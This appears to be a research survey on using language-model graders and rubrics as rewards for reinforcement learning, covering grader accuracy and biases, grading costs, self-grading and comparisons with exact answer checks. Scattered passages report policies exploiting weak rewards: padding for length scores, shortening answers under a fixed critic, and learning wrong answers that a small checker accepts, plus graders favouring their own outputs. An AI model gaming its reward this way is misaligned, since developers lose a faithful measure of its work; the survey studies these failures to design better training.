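Suppose a grader scores two outputs from 1 to 5 in each category. Output A is long, varied and well written, but contains serious errors. Output B is shorter and less varied, but accurate. The gate in the last column gives a reward of 0 to any output with a correctness score below 4.

| Output | Length | Diversity | Quality | Correctness | Equal weights | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
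| A | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4.0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

With equal weights, A scores a quarter of a point higher than B. If they were the only two rollouts in a GRPO group, A would get an advantage of +1 and B −1, however small the gap, and the policy would learn to write more like A. With the gate, B would get +1 and A −1, so the policy would learn to write more like B.

With the other weights at 1, a correctness weight above 1.33 also puts B ahead. At a weight of 2, A earns 3.6 and B earns 4.0, but a third output with scores of 5, 5, 5 and 3 would beat both with 4.2 despite its errors. The policy can still trade correctness for other qualities at a rate set by the weight, whereas a gate rules out that trade below its threshold.

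*Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards* tests another option, which is to multiply the scores, in its case measures of length, repetition and relevance. But in the example, A still scores higher, with a product of 200 to B's 180. Multiplication works like a gate only if a failed criterion scores 0 or close to it.

Gates also have drawbacks. Early in training, every rollout for a difficult prompt may fail the gate, so the policy learns nothing from that prompt. A gate also magnifies grading errors near the threshold. If the grader mistakenly gave B a 3 for correctness, B's equal-weight average would fall from 3.75 to 3.25, but its gated reward would fall to 0. A gate on correctness does not prevent padding either. If filler raised B's length score from 3 to 5, B's reward would rise by 0.5 with or without the gate.

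A developer can look for such problems before training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edits answers to compare several ways of combining criteria, recording how much each edit changes the reward under each one.

### How often graders agree with people

Rao and Callison-Burch tested graders on college chemistry exams, using 1,240 student answers that people had marked against 27 yes/no criteria. On 819 held-out decisions, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the human marks 78.0% of the time. Adding five marked examples to the prompt raised agreement to 80.7%, correcting 54 decisions but introducing 32 new errors. In earlier work, a much smaller model fine-tuned for this task reached 86.8%.

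A grader that judges each criterion with 78% accuracy and makes independent errors would get all seven verdicts on a seven-item rubric right only about 18% of the time. Some errors would cancel out in the total, and others would affect every rollout alike. The exam results therefore don't show directly how often the grader would put two rollouts in the wrong order.

Agreement also depends on the type of criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch built a set of 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with reference labels from a language model, so their test doesn't measure agreement with people. Gemini 3 Flash matched the yes/no label for factual accuracy in 87% of cases. On graded scales for satisfaction, helpfulness, naturalness and specificity, it chose the exact label in only 38% to 58% of cases, but came within one step in 85% to 93%. A one-step error has little effect on an average, but it can change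 whether a response passes a gate. A yes/no question may be safer for a gate, although the test had only one such criterion, so the higher agreement could be due to the subject rather than the format.

The choice of grader made a larger difference. In a further test on 80 of these conversations, Gemini 3 Flash matched 60.4% of all labels, GPT-5.4-nano 51.0% and Llama 3.1 8B 19.4%.

Even capable graders disagree. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agreed on 78.5% of decisions about research reports. They disagreed on about 28% of the criteria that called for critical analysis, and on about 15% of those that concerned depth or listing items.

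A good rubric can improve a grader's judgement. Gunjal and colleagues took 3,027 answers approved by clinicians and had OpenAI's o3 make a worse version of each. Graders of every size picked the better answer more often with a rubric for that question than without one, and the smaller graders gained most. Rubrics written from a reference answer helped more than those written without one. But the test was easier than ranking rollouts, because o3 had made one answer worse on purpose and people had checked that it was worse.

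### Position, length and a grader's own style

When a grader compares two answers, the order of the answers can affect which one it chooses. Scoring one output at a time avoids this, but the order of the response options can still matter. Rao and Callison-Burch normally shuffle the options. Without shuffling, accuracy fell by 0.4 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 4.3 for GPT-5.4-nano, but rose by 4.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. They ran each configuration only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

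Gemini 3 Flash flagged 70% of the chatbot responses that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long. It would therefore often fail to penalise padding, though this does not prove a bias towards long answers. Code can enforce a word limit far more reliably.

Pombal and colleagues measured how much graders favour their own outputs. For criteria that an output had failed, they counted how often the grader passed it anyway. They then divided the grader's rate for its own outputs by its rate for outputs from unrelated models, so a ratio above 1 indicates self-preference.

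On simple instructions that code can check, such as avoiding commas, 11 of 12 graders had a ratio above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. The effect was much stronger when graders had to decide whether programs would pass particular tests. GPT-5 had a ratio of about 20. It was also the most accurate grader, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but its few mistakes were far more likely to favour its own code. When Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how hard they were to judge, this preference remained in three of the four groups.

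The medical conversations had no objective answers, so a majority vote of five models served as the reference. Relative to their usual strictness, GPT-5 scored itself more than 4 points higher out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B scored itself nearly 11 points higher. The two Llama graders were less lenient towards their own failures than towards those of unrelated models. Self-preference was stronger for negative criteria, which include most pitfalls, and for topics such as communication and emergency referrals.

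If a grader's self-preference added the same bonus to every rollout, the bonus would cancel out in GRPO. Self-preference would affect training if the grader gave a larger bonus to rollouts that resembled its own writing. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking, but they did not test this in training.

Splitting a judgement into criteria offers limited protection against self-preference. Graders showed about as much self-preference with rubrics as with a single rating, and much more when they compared two answers directly. A majority vote among five models from different families reduced it but did not remove it. A mixed panel can also be less accurate than its best member. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, Gemini 3 Flash alone matched 60.4% of the labels, while its combined vote with the two weaker models matched 57.1%.

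## What grading costs and what it saves

Every extra rollout, criterion or grader requires more language model computation, and training can't update the policy on a batch until the grades arrive. The grader may still save time or money, depending on what it replaces.

### Counting the calls

Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EVOLM*, trained on 64 prompts per step with 8 rollouts each. If each prompt has a rubric with 10 criteria, a step of that size requires:

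64 prompts × 8 rollouts × 10 criteria = 5,120 judgements

For a training step with 512 rollouts and a ten-criterion rubric, a grader that judges each criterion separately needs 5,120 calls. If one call covers the whole rubric, the step needs 512. A panel of five graders multiplies either figure by five. Using one call per rollout takes less compute, mainly because the grader reads each rollout once instead of ten times, but the verdicts on different criteria can then influence one another.

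Writing rubrics also takes work. A developer who uses a fixed rubric for each prompt can produce it once and reuse it for every rollout. With 8 rollouts per prompt and five passes through the data, each rubric is used for 40 gradings. Methods that generate rubrics during training can require much more compute. According to Li and colleagues, one such method, RLCER, generates a rubric for each rollout and needs N² grading calls for N rollouts. With 8 rollouts per prompt, that is 64 calls per prompt and 4,096 per step.

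Some grading is wasted because the EVOLM program discards groups whose rollouts all get the same score, which give GRPO no training signal. It then samples more groups until it has 64 usable ones. If it discarded half the groups, a step would need about 1,024 whole-rubric calls instead of 512.

The time grading takes can matter more than the price of the grader calls. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (Ye, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. With about 11 criteria per conversation and 4 rollouts, grading took roughly 70–80% of the time in each training step in early experiments, even though the grader had as many processors as the policy.

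Calls to an outside provider can also fail or hit rate limits, which delays the next update (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, 2026). If one call in a thousand fails at random, a step with 512 calls has about a 60% chance of finishing without a failure. With 5,120 calls, the chance is below 1%. The program has to retry failed calls, because treating them as unmet criteria would penalise rollouts at random. Li and colleagues reduced idle time by generating new batches while the policy trained on earlier ones, but this meant the policy sometimes learned from rollouts from a version up to four steps older.

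### A training run with $12 of grading

In a small run, Rao and Callison-Burch trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 321 prompts from AdvancedIF, a benchmark of complicated instructions, and used another 81 for validation. Experts had prepared an average of 7.44 yes/no criteria per prompt, and Gemini 3 Flash judged the responses. With 32 prompts per step and 8 rollouts per prompt, 50 steps required about 95,000 judgements.

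The grading cost about $12, or roughly 0.0125 cents per judgement and 0.1 cents per rollout. That excludes the cost of computing for the policy and of the experts' work on about 3,000 criteria. At five minutes per criterion, that work would have taken 250 hours.

The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell to 0.793 and 0.698 in the next two. The validation score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 at step 25, but fell to 0.629 by step 45. About half of the grading money therefore went to steps after the validation score had peaked.

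The grader's scores fell on both the training and validation prompts, which is not the usual pattern of reward hacking. The policy's choice of tokens also became less varied in the later passes, but this run is not enough to establish what caused the decline in scores.

Even the gain at step 25 is uncertain. Rao and Callison-Burch picked the best of ten checkpoints using the same 81 prompts they used to measure the gain, which tends to exaggerate it. When they generated new responses and had GPT-5.4-mini grade them, the gain shrank from 0.039 to 0.023, which is small enough to be due to chance. Scores improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, while some criteria about content and facts remained unmet.

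Checking the policy regularly would have cost little, because grading one response to each of the 81 validation prompts costs about 8 cents at the same rate.

### When a grader saves money

The table compares ways to score the 512 outputs from one step. The grader's price is based on the rate from the AdvancedIF run. The times for the agent and the expert are assumptions for illustration.

| Way of scoring 512 outputs | Work required |
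|---|---|
| Match each answer to a key | 512 text comparisons, at almost no cost |
| Grade ten criteria in separate calls | 5,120 calls, about 65 cents |
| Fine-tune three copies of a model per output, as in SEAL | 1,536 runs, about 12 hours on two H100s |
| Run an agent for an hour per output | 512 hours of agent time |
| Have an expert spend ten minutes per output | About 85 hours of work |

Where an exact check is cheap, a grader only adds expense. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that unit tests are cheap to run, whereas each check of a factual claim is expensive. For SEAL, the saving depends on the grader's price. If an H100 costs $3 an hour, the fine-tuning costs about $72. A grader at the table's price saves nearly all of that, but one at a hundred times that price saves almost nothing. Even the more expensive grader would probably save a great deal compared with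 an expert or a long agent run. A developer could spend the savings on more samples, though the grader's scores would be less faithful to the true objective.

The comparison changes if experts have to write the rubrics. Suppose a rubric costs $20 and is used for 40 gradings. That adds 50 cents to each grading, about 500 times what Rao and Callison-Burch spent on their grader per rollout. Switching to a cheaper grader would then barely reduce the total cost, while reusing the rubrics would reduce it much more.

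A language model can write rubrics for much less money. Ye and colleagues trained a model on 4,000 synthetic examples, and it improved, but less than with the physicians' examples.

### Small graders with more specific rubrics

A small grader costs less per call but has trouble with criteria that require reasoning. Li and colleagues kept a 1.7-billion-parameter grader and trained Qwen3-8B to write better rubrics for it. Qwen3-8B was also the policy, and training switched between the two roles every 50 steps.

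To score a candidate rubric, the grader uses it to mark two responses to the same prompt, one of which the program presumes to be better. The rubric's reward is:

reward = 0.7 × (better response's score − worse response's score) + 0.3 × format

Format is 1 if the rubric has a valid structure and 0 otherwise. People don't label the pairs. One way to build them is to assume the current policy's response is better than one from 20 to 100 steps earlier. That assumption would fail in a run like the one on AdvancedIF, where later responses were worse.

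One prompt asks for the largest area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. Before training, Qwen3-8B wrote five equally weighted criteria, such as whether the response correctly calculates the maximum area. The grader has to work out the mathematics to apply them. The rubric written after training gives 80% of the weight to stating the correct answer, 144, so the grader mostly has to check for that number. The larger model solves the problem once, and the small grader uses the result to score all eight rollouts. But if the larger model gets the answer wrong, the grader will probably reward the same error.

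With the 1.7-billion-parameter grader, the policy averaged 69.3% over twelve benchmarks, compared with 66.7% when GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics. Nearly all of this gap comes from one coding benchmark, HumanEval+, where the scores were 86.2% and 58.7%. The average difference across the other eleven is about 0.3 points. It is safer to conclude that the trained rubrics were about as useful as GPT-4.1's in most areas, without the expense of GPT-4.1.

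The policy averaged 66.5% with a 4-billion-parameter grader, 67.1% with 8 billion and 69.0% with 14 billion. Some of these differences may be noise, so they don't show that a larger grader reliably helps.

Using the cheaper grader requires the developer to train the rubric writer, which adds one step for every step of policy training. The criteria also have to stay simple enough for the small grader to apply, which is a serious limitation in medicine. On pairs of HealthBench responses, the small grader with the trained rubrics agreed only 58.4% of the time with GPT-4.1, which used the physicians' rubrics. With rubrics from GPT-4.1, the small grader's agreement fell to 52.5%.

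### Checking only the most doubtful claims

A long answer can contain dozens of facts, and checking all of them is slow. RLAC (Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic) trains a second model, the critic, to choose which facts to check. For a biography, the critic picks a claim it predicts is false, and an outside checker compares the claim with Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the reward is 1 for the critic and 0 for the policy, and the reverse if it is true.

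Wu and colleagues used 120 people as training topics, with 10 biographies per person and 4 claims per biography:

120 × 10 × 4 = 4,800 checks per round

The longest RLAC run with Qwen3-8B made 76,800 checks, equal to 16 rounds of 4,800. An exhaustive method, which checked every claim, made about 439,000. For eight-sentence biographies, 88.9% of claims were correct with RLAC and 86.7% with the exhaustive method. The RLAC biographies contained slightly fewer correct claims on average (24.3 compared with 25.1), but also fewer errors.

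The number of checks doesn't account for all the computation, because the critic also has to be trained and has to generate every proposal. Skipping the critic's training is risky. In a test with the smaller Qwen3-4B, the policy learned to write less when the critic stayed fixed. Its biographies averaged 17.8 correct claims, down from 19.6 before the policy was trained, while the policy with a trained critic reached 21.6. About 82% of claims were correct with either critic, so the drop would have been missed if only that percentage had been measured.

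RLAC also needs a reliable checker. When Wu and colleagues replaced the checker's results with random labels, accuracy fell slightly below that of the untrained model. The method therefore suits tasks with a reliable but expensive checker, and is harder to justify where the only available checker is another language model.

In coding, RLAC ran about 192,000 tests, compared with 7.86 million for a method that ran all the available tests, and RLAC's average benchmark score was 0.7 to 0.9 points higher. RLAC also trained on 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000, which may be the more valuable saving because unit tests take little compute to run.

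### Letting the policy grade itself

A separate grader needs its own processors, which may sit idle while the policy trains. Ye and colleagues avoided this by having the policy, Qwen3-32B, grade its own rollouts with HealthBench's physician-written rubrics. They trained it on the benchmark's 4,000 easier conversations and tested it on the 1,000 hardest.

The version with a separate grader used 32 processors for training and 32 for grading. Self-grading used 32 in total and still took less time per step:

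| Stage of training | Separate grader, 64 processors | Self-grading, 32 processors |
|---|---|---|
| First 40 steps | 390 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Steps 1,205 to 1,245 | 510 seconds | 381 seconds |

Self-grading cut total processor time per step by about two-thirds because it used half as many processors for less time. Ye and colleagues caution that the savings depend heavily on how they set up the software.

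Self-grading did not reduce the final score either. With GPT-4.1 as an outside grader, the model trained on its own grades scored 0.500 on the hard conversations, compared with 0.446 for the model trained with a separate, fixed copy of Qwen3-32B as its grader and 0.147 for the original model. The policy's ability to apply the rubrics, measured against physicians' judgements, improved slightly during training.

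The main drawback of having a model grade its own answers is that the score is no longer independent. Before training, Qwen3-32B scored its own answers on the hard conversations at 0.288, while GPT-4.1 scored them at 0.147. Like the self-preference that Pombal and colleagues measured, this leniency would distort training if it raised the scores of some rollouts more than others. The grader also changes whenever the policy does, so a rising training score could mean better answers or more lenient grading. To tell which, a developer still has to pay for an outside grader from time to time.

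The trained model's answers also became longer and less clear, even as they covered more of what the physicians wanted. Self-grading may work less well for weaker models, since Qwen3-8B benefited from an additional 1,000 examples of GPT-4.1's grading, whereas Qwen3-32B did worse with them. These results all come from HealthBench, where physicians wrote detailed rubrics, so they don't show that a model can grade itself as well with vaguer rubrics.

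### Training without a grader

Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation (RGSD) removes the grader from training altogether. It relies on the fact that a model writes much better answers when it can see the rubric. For Qwen-2.5-7B, adding the rubric to the prompt raised the share of the rubric that its medical answers satisfied from 33% to 78%. RGSD trains the model to write more like this without seeing the rubric:

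1. The policy sees only the prompt and writes one response.
2. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, sees the prompt and the rubric. It reads the policy's response and calculates, at each position, how probable it considers every possible next token.
3. The training algorithm moves the policy's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The policy gets separate feedback on every token, unlike in GRPO. The teacher has to process each response once, but it doesn't generate any text or grade the response.

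Rezaei and colleagues compared RGSD with GRPO on four Qwen models, using 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts. GRPO sampled 16 rollouts per prompt in each of five passes, and GPT-4o-mini graded each rollout in a single call. That made 80 calls per prompt, or about 1.0 million calls for medicine and 1.6 million for science. At the AdvancedIF run's rate of a tenth of a cent per rollout, grading would cost about $1,000 for medicine and $1,600 for science, though that run used different rubrics and a different grader. RGSD needed no grading calls during training.

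RGSD and GRPO raised scores by about the same amount. When GPT-5.4 graded the final models, RGSD had raised the average score by 6.1 points in medicine and 4.9 in science, compared with 5.9 and 4.5 for GRPO. Most of these results come from a single run per model, so such small differences don't show that either method is better. For the two Qwen-2.5 models, GRPO's best versions wrote answers 1.4 to 1.8 times as long as RGSD's. In an automated audit of one pair of medical models, 45% of the GRPO model's claims were false by the end of training, compared with 35% for RGSD and 31% before training.

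When Rezaei and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with gpt-oss-120b, a larger and stronger grader, GRPO overtook RGSD on the main science test, bringing Qwen-2.5-7B to 39.2% compared with RGSD's 35.9%. In medicine, the two methods scored almost the same, at 36.7% and 36.8%. A developer who can afford a strong grader may therefore get better results by using it during training.

RGSD still needs a rubric for every training prompt, and the teacher can't pass on anything the original model can't do when given the rubric. On the main tests, the policy recovered about 20% of the benefit of seeing the rubric in medicine and 11% in science. Before choosing RGSD, a developer can measure that benefit by having the untrained model answer a sample of prompts with and without the rubric. If the scores barely differ, the teacher has little to pass on.

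## Results of rubric rewards compared with task rewards

The most direct way to measure how much a substitute reward lowers performance is to train the same model twice, changing only the reward. The SEAL team reported no such pair of runs. The closest comparisons come from mathematics, where researchers can test a grader against an exact check.

### What a fair comparison needs

The policy trained on rubric rewards and the one trained on task rewards should start from the same model and train on the same prompts, with the same number of steps and rollouts. Even then, the training budgets may differ, because a large grader adds computation that the step count doesn't include. The grader also adds knowledge. If it can solve problems that the policy can't, its scores pass on some of that ability, whereas an answer key supplies only the answers.

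Rubric and task rewards should be compared on a measure that neither used in training. If a grader favours confident wording, a policy trained on its scores will learn to sound confident, and its scores from that grader on the final test will rise whether or not its answers have improved. An exact-match test favours a policy trained on exact matches, so a better result from the rubric-trained policy on that test is more convincing.

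Two training runs with the same reward can also end with different scores by chance. Repeated runs show how large that variation is, and choosing checkpoints on separate prompts avoids the score inflation that probably affected the AdvancedIF run.

### Graders and answer checkers in mathematics

In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, researchers at Meta and two universities trained Qwen3-1.7B on 3,000 mathematics problems at a time, using several rewards. The task reward came from Math-Verify, a rule-based program that compares the final answer with the answer key. The alternative reward came from a grader built on Qwen3-32B, which reads the whole solution, reasons about it and scores it. The grader had no written list of criteria, so the experiment tests LLM grading in general more than it tests rubrics.

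The team first trained the grader. They sampled 16 solutions per problem from the policy and had another model, GPT-OSS-120B, label each one correct or incorrect. They then rewarded the grader for matching these labels on a balanced set of 18,774 solutions. They trained two versions of the grader, one with access to the answer key and one without.

One set of training problems had answers that Math-Verify can check, and the other had answers too complex for it to check. The table shows the policies' average scores in five mathematics contests, with 16 attempts per problem.

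| Reward | Trained on easy-to-check problems | Trained on hard-to-check problems |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 35.2% | 35.2% |
| Reward model trained on preferences | 37.3% | 36.0% |
| Math-Verify with the answer key | 39.6% | 35.7% |
| Trained grader with the answer key | 40.9% | 43.2% |
| Trained grader without the answer key | 41.2% | 43.4% |

The grader roughly matched the exact check on the easy-to-check problems. Each contest has about 30 problems, so a lead of 1.3 to 1.6 points is about two problems out of 150. The study gives no margin of error for these averages.

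On the hard-to-check problems, the grader led Math-Verify by more than 7 points, partly because the team had selected problems that Math-Verify couldn't check, which made the task reward faulty. The best results for each reward are a more useful comparison. Training on hard-to-check problems with the grader and no answer key scored 3.8 points higher than training on easy-to-check ones with Math-Verify. A developer with a strong grader can therefore use problems that an exact checker would have to leave out.

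Some of the HMMT 2024 scores are exact multiples of 1/30, which would be rare for averages over 16 attempts. The trained grader still leads on both sets when this contest is excluded.

With the answer key, the grader was 92% accurate on held-out solutions, about 10 points higher than without it, but policies trained with the two versions were almost equally good. The grader could still judge the reasoning without the key, and a 32-billion-parameter model can often tell whether a much smaller one has made a mistake. When Qwen3-1.7B graded its own solutions without a key, it improved only to 38.8%. Training this small grader did not help, and its policy ended at 37.8%.

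The policy's score also depended on whose solutions the grader had learned to judge. With Qwen3-32B as a grader without special training, the policy reached 41.9%. Training the grader on solutions from two other models gave 41.1% and 40.4%, while training it on the policy's own solutions gave the 43.4% in the table.

The team also tested the policies, which were trained only on mathematics, on physics problems. OpenAI's o3 marked the final answers, so this measure also relies on a grader, but o3 played no part in the rewards. The untrained policy scored 15.6%. After training on the hard-to-check problems, it scored 16.0% with rewards from Math-Verify, 18.8% with rewards from the trained grader, and 19.4% when that grader had the answer key. Rewards from the Qwen3-32B grader without special training raised the physics score by less than a point, though they raised the mathematics score by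 nearly 7 points.

### A checker that made the policy worse

Another experiment in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* shows how badly a weak grader can do. The team trained Qwen3-4B-Base with three checkers, all of which saw the answer key. They used two datasets, one mainly of contest problems with short answers and one that required more complex answers, such as matrices, inequalities and piecewise functions. The figures are averages over eight benchmarks.

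| Checker | Trained on simple answers | Trained on complex answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Math-Verify | 28.7% | 16.3% |
| general-verifier, 1.5 billion parameters | 29.9% | 9.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.5% | 31.8% |

The choice of checker made little difference when answers were simple, but when they were complex, training with the small language model left the policy worse than before. The policy's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest with whole-number answers, fell from 12.5% to 0.4%, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 22.7%.

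The small checker had looked adequate before the collapse, agreeing with human labels on 83% of 168 answers, compared with 95% for GPT-OSS-120B. Math-Verify agreed on only 6%, but the team had chosen answers on which Math-Verify and o3 disagreed, so that figure is a poor measure of its usual accuracy. The collapse may have happened because the policy learned to give a kind of wrong answer that the small checker accepts.

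The same small checker was harmless in the experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, where it beat Math-Verify 37.7% to 35.7% on hard-to-check problems. The two experiments used different policies and very different amounts of data (3,000 and about 249,000 problems), so it isn't clear which difference mattered. GPT-OSS-120B also had an advantage on the complex problems because it wrote them and supplied the reference answers.

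*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open model, found only a modest gap between checkers. Over 450 training steps, language-model checkers beat Math-Verify by an average of 2.0% on science and mathematics tasks.

### Adding a rubric to an exact check

A developer who has a reliable answer key can keep it and use a rubric to reward the reasoning as well. This is the idea behind RLCER, which Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, developed at ByteDance. The policy writes criteria for its own reasoning, and a separate, fixed model judges whether each rollout meets them. The program keeps a criterion only if two conditions hold:

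- some rollouts meet it and others don't
- meeting it has a correlation above 0.2 with getting the right answer, across the rollouts for that question

In the island problem, only the two correct rollouts of the four meet the criterion "counts the ways to choose four islands", so its correlation with correctness is 1. All but the guess meet "multiplies the individual probabilities correctly", which gives a correlation of 0.58. The filter would keep both criteria. It would discard "gives the answer as a fraction", which has a correlation of −0.58 because both wrong rollouts used fractions and one correct rollout used a decimal.

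The reward adds the two parts:

reward = answer score + rubric score

The answer score is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the rubric score runs from 0 to 1. The total reward is therefore at least 1 for a right answer and at most 0 for a wrong one. The rubric only affects the ranking among right answers and among wrong answers, so well-presented reasoning can't make up for an error in the result.

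Sheng and colleagues trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on 17,000 mathematics questions for up to 1,500 steps. They compared RLCER with training on the answer score alone, starting from the same checkpoints, and measured accuracy on seven mathematics and science test sets with 16 responses per question. In a simple average of the published scores, RLCER raised accuracy from 46.9% to 48.3% for the larger model and from 42.1% to 42.9% for the smaller one.

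The gains are small and reported without uncertainty estimates. The largest improvement in mathematics was 2.7 points on the 2024 AIME, equivalent to less than one problem out of 30. The larger model also lost 1.8 points on medical questions. A consistent lead is more meaningful, however, because the final measure was answer correctness, which the simpler reward trains for directly. RLCER also used more computation to write and apply the rubrics.

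Sheng and colleagues also trained a policy on the rubric score alone. Its accuracy on two mathematics contests still rose during training, while the accuracy of a policy trained on random rubric scores did not improve and at one point dropped suddenly. This shows that a rubric can give the policy information about correctness. However, the program still used the answer key to decide which criteria to keep, so a developer without a key could not run this method.

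*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines exact checks and grading in a different way. The tasks, such as reading a chart or counting objects, involve images, and each has its own rubric. If code can check a criterion, a language model finds the relevant value in the response and code compares it with the target. The language model isn't shown the target, so it can't copy it by mistake. A grader handles the remaining criteria and gives 0, half or full credit. If the response fails one essential criterion, or only partly meets two, the whole reward is zero.

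The team trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model that processes both images and text, for 1,000 steps with 8 rollouts per prompt. They compared the rubric reward with an exact check of the answer and averaged the results over 15 benchmarks:

| Training set | Examples after filtering | Exact check | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 9,551 | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 26,070 | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 55,550 | 77.4 | 78.2 |

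The rubric reward scored higher on all three sets, by 0.8 to 1.7 points. In the final tests, code marked the fixed-form answers and GPT-4o-mini marked the open-ended ones. But Yu and colleagues saved ten checkpoints per run and reported the one with the best average on the same 15 benchmarks. This probably inflates both scores, and a lead of about a point could be partly due to chance differences between the selected checkpoints.

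The rubric reward also used more outside knowledge. Several leading models wrote the rubrics and provided the examples for training the grader, whereas the exact check used only the answers. The team also rescaled scores within each group of rollouts, so the result supports the full method more than the rubrics alone.

Combining rewards doesn't always help. In the Tülu 3 experiments, adding a learned reward model's scores to verified rewards lowered performance on school mathematics. That reward model scored general preferences, whereas Sheng and colleagues kept only criteria that correlated with correct answers, and Yu and colleagues let failure on an essential criterion override the others.

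### Rubrics and simple ratings in medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues compared their rubrics with simpler forms of grading, not with a task reward, on open-ended medical and science questions. Each time, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. In the simplest baseline, the grader rated each response from 1 to 10 without guidance, and in a stronger one it also saw a reference answer.

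The best rubric reward, a single rating guided by the question's own rubric, beat the unguided rating by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. These gains are relative, so a 31% gain would raise a score of 20% to about 26%. The rubric reward's lead over the rating made with a reference answer was much smaller.

The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller than the gain on HealthBench but more trustworthy, because GPQA-Diamond has an answer key. GPT-4o-mini graded both the training rollouts and the HealthBench answers, so any mistakes it makes consistently could have raised both the training reward and the HealthBench score. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics limit this problem but don't remove it. The 95% intervals for GPQA-Diamond come from ten test runs with the answer options in different orders, so they don't measure variation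 between training runs.

Gunjal and colleagues ran another experiment that helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. They trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on another 1,000.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Rating without guidance | 23.9% |
| Rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
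| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

Showing the grader a reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2. A rubric written without the reference did about as well as the reference alone. The difference was 0.3 points, which is too small to matter, although the paper describes it as significant.

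Physicians' rubrics gave no advantage over model-written ones, even though physicians' rubrics also defined the final test. The 1.1-point gap may be noise, because what appears to be the same set-up as the 35.9% run scored 37.2% in another table of the same paper. Removing the labels that set the criteria's weights raised that score to 38.8%. Differences of a point or two between rubric designs are therefore hard to interpret.

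Rubrics had a more consistent advantage over unguided ratings. Across graders of different sizes, policies scored between 25.0% and 27.9% when trained with rubrics and between 22.0% and 25.4% when trained with unguided ratings. The gap was largest with the smallest grader, at 4.7 points.

For general chat, training improved the policy when the grader compared responses in pairs, but not when it scored them one at a time. The Meta-led team had Qwen3-1.7B grade its own responses to 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. GPT-4.1, which took no part in training, then compared the trained policies' responses to difficult prompts with those of a fixed baseline. The untrained policy won 6.4% of comparisons. Scoring one response at a time gave 5.3%, while comparing every pair gave 8.5%, with margins of error of about 0.8 points. The best learned reward model gave 6.0%. With 8 rollouts, comparing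 every pair in both orders takes 56 judgements instead of 8. Rubric rewards normally score one response at a time, so they may also fail to improve the policy when a small grader has only general instructions.

### Supported claims and complete answers

*From Refuse to Richness* isolates the effect of the reward more cleanly than most of this work. Its goal is long answers that are both accurate and complete. The researchers, from Peking University and Xiaomi, kept the training prompts, settings and graders fixed and compared five rewards built from four measures:

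- Grounding is 1 if every factual sentence has support in the supplied document, or in general knowledge when there is no document. One unsupported sentence makes it 0.
- Coverage measures how much of the question's rubric the answer includes. Required points earn up to 0.8, and optional points earn the other 0.2 only when all the required ones are present.
- Detail rises with the number of supported sentences, whatever they are about.
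- Relevance is 1 if a grader prefers the answer to one from the untrained model.

The generic proxy in the table is the grounding score plus a tenth of the detail score and a tenth of the relevance score. The first combined reward weights grounding and coverage equally, and the second is the 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 mixture described earlier. The results are for Qwen3-4B, trained on 4,000 prompts, half of them with documents.

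| Reward | Fully grounded answers | Rubric coverage | Claims per answer | Creative-writing wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 20.8% |
| Grounding only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| Generic proxy | 30.8% | 41.8% | 19.9 | 20.6% |
| Grounding and coverage | 25.8% | 48.0% | 23.0 | 18.0% |
| Grounding, coverage and relevance | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 29.2% |
| Coverage only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 37.6% |

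Each policy mostly learned what it was rewarded for. Rewarding only grounding led to shorter answers that left out more of what the questions asked for. When only coverage was rewarded, the policy made more than twice as many claims as the untrained model, and fewer than one in ten of its answers were fully grounded. The three-part reward improved every measure, but it improved grounding much less than the grounding reward alone did.

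The drop to 9.7% may reflect longer answers rather than less reliable claims, because an answer is fully grounded only if every claim in it is supported. If each claim independently had a 92% chance of being supported, about 37% of answers with 12 claims would be fully grounded, 26% of those with 16, and 5% of those with 36. The training curves fit this explanation, since the share of supported claims changed much less than the share of fully grounded answers.

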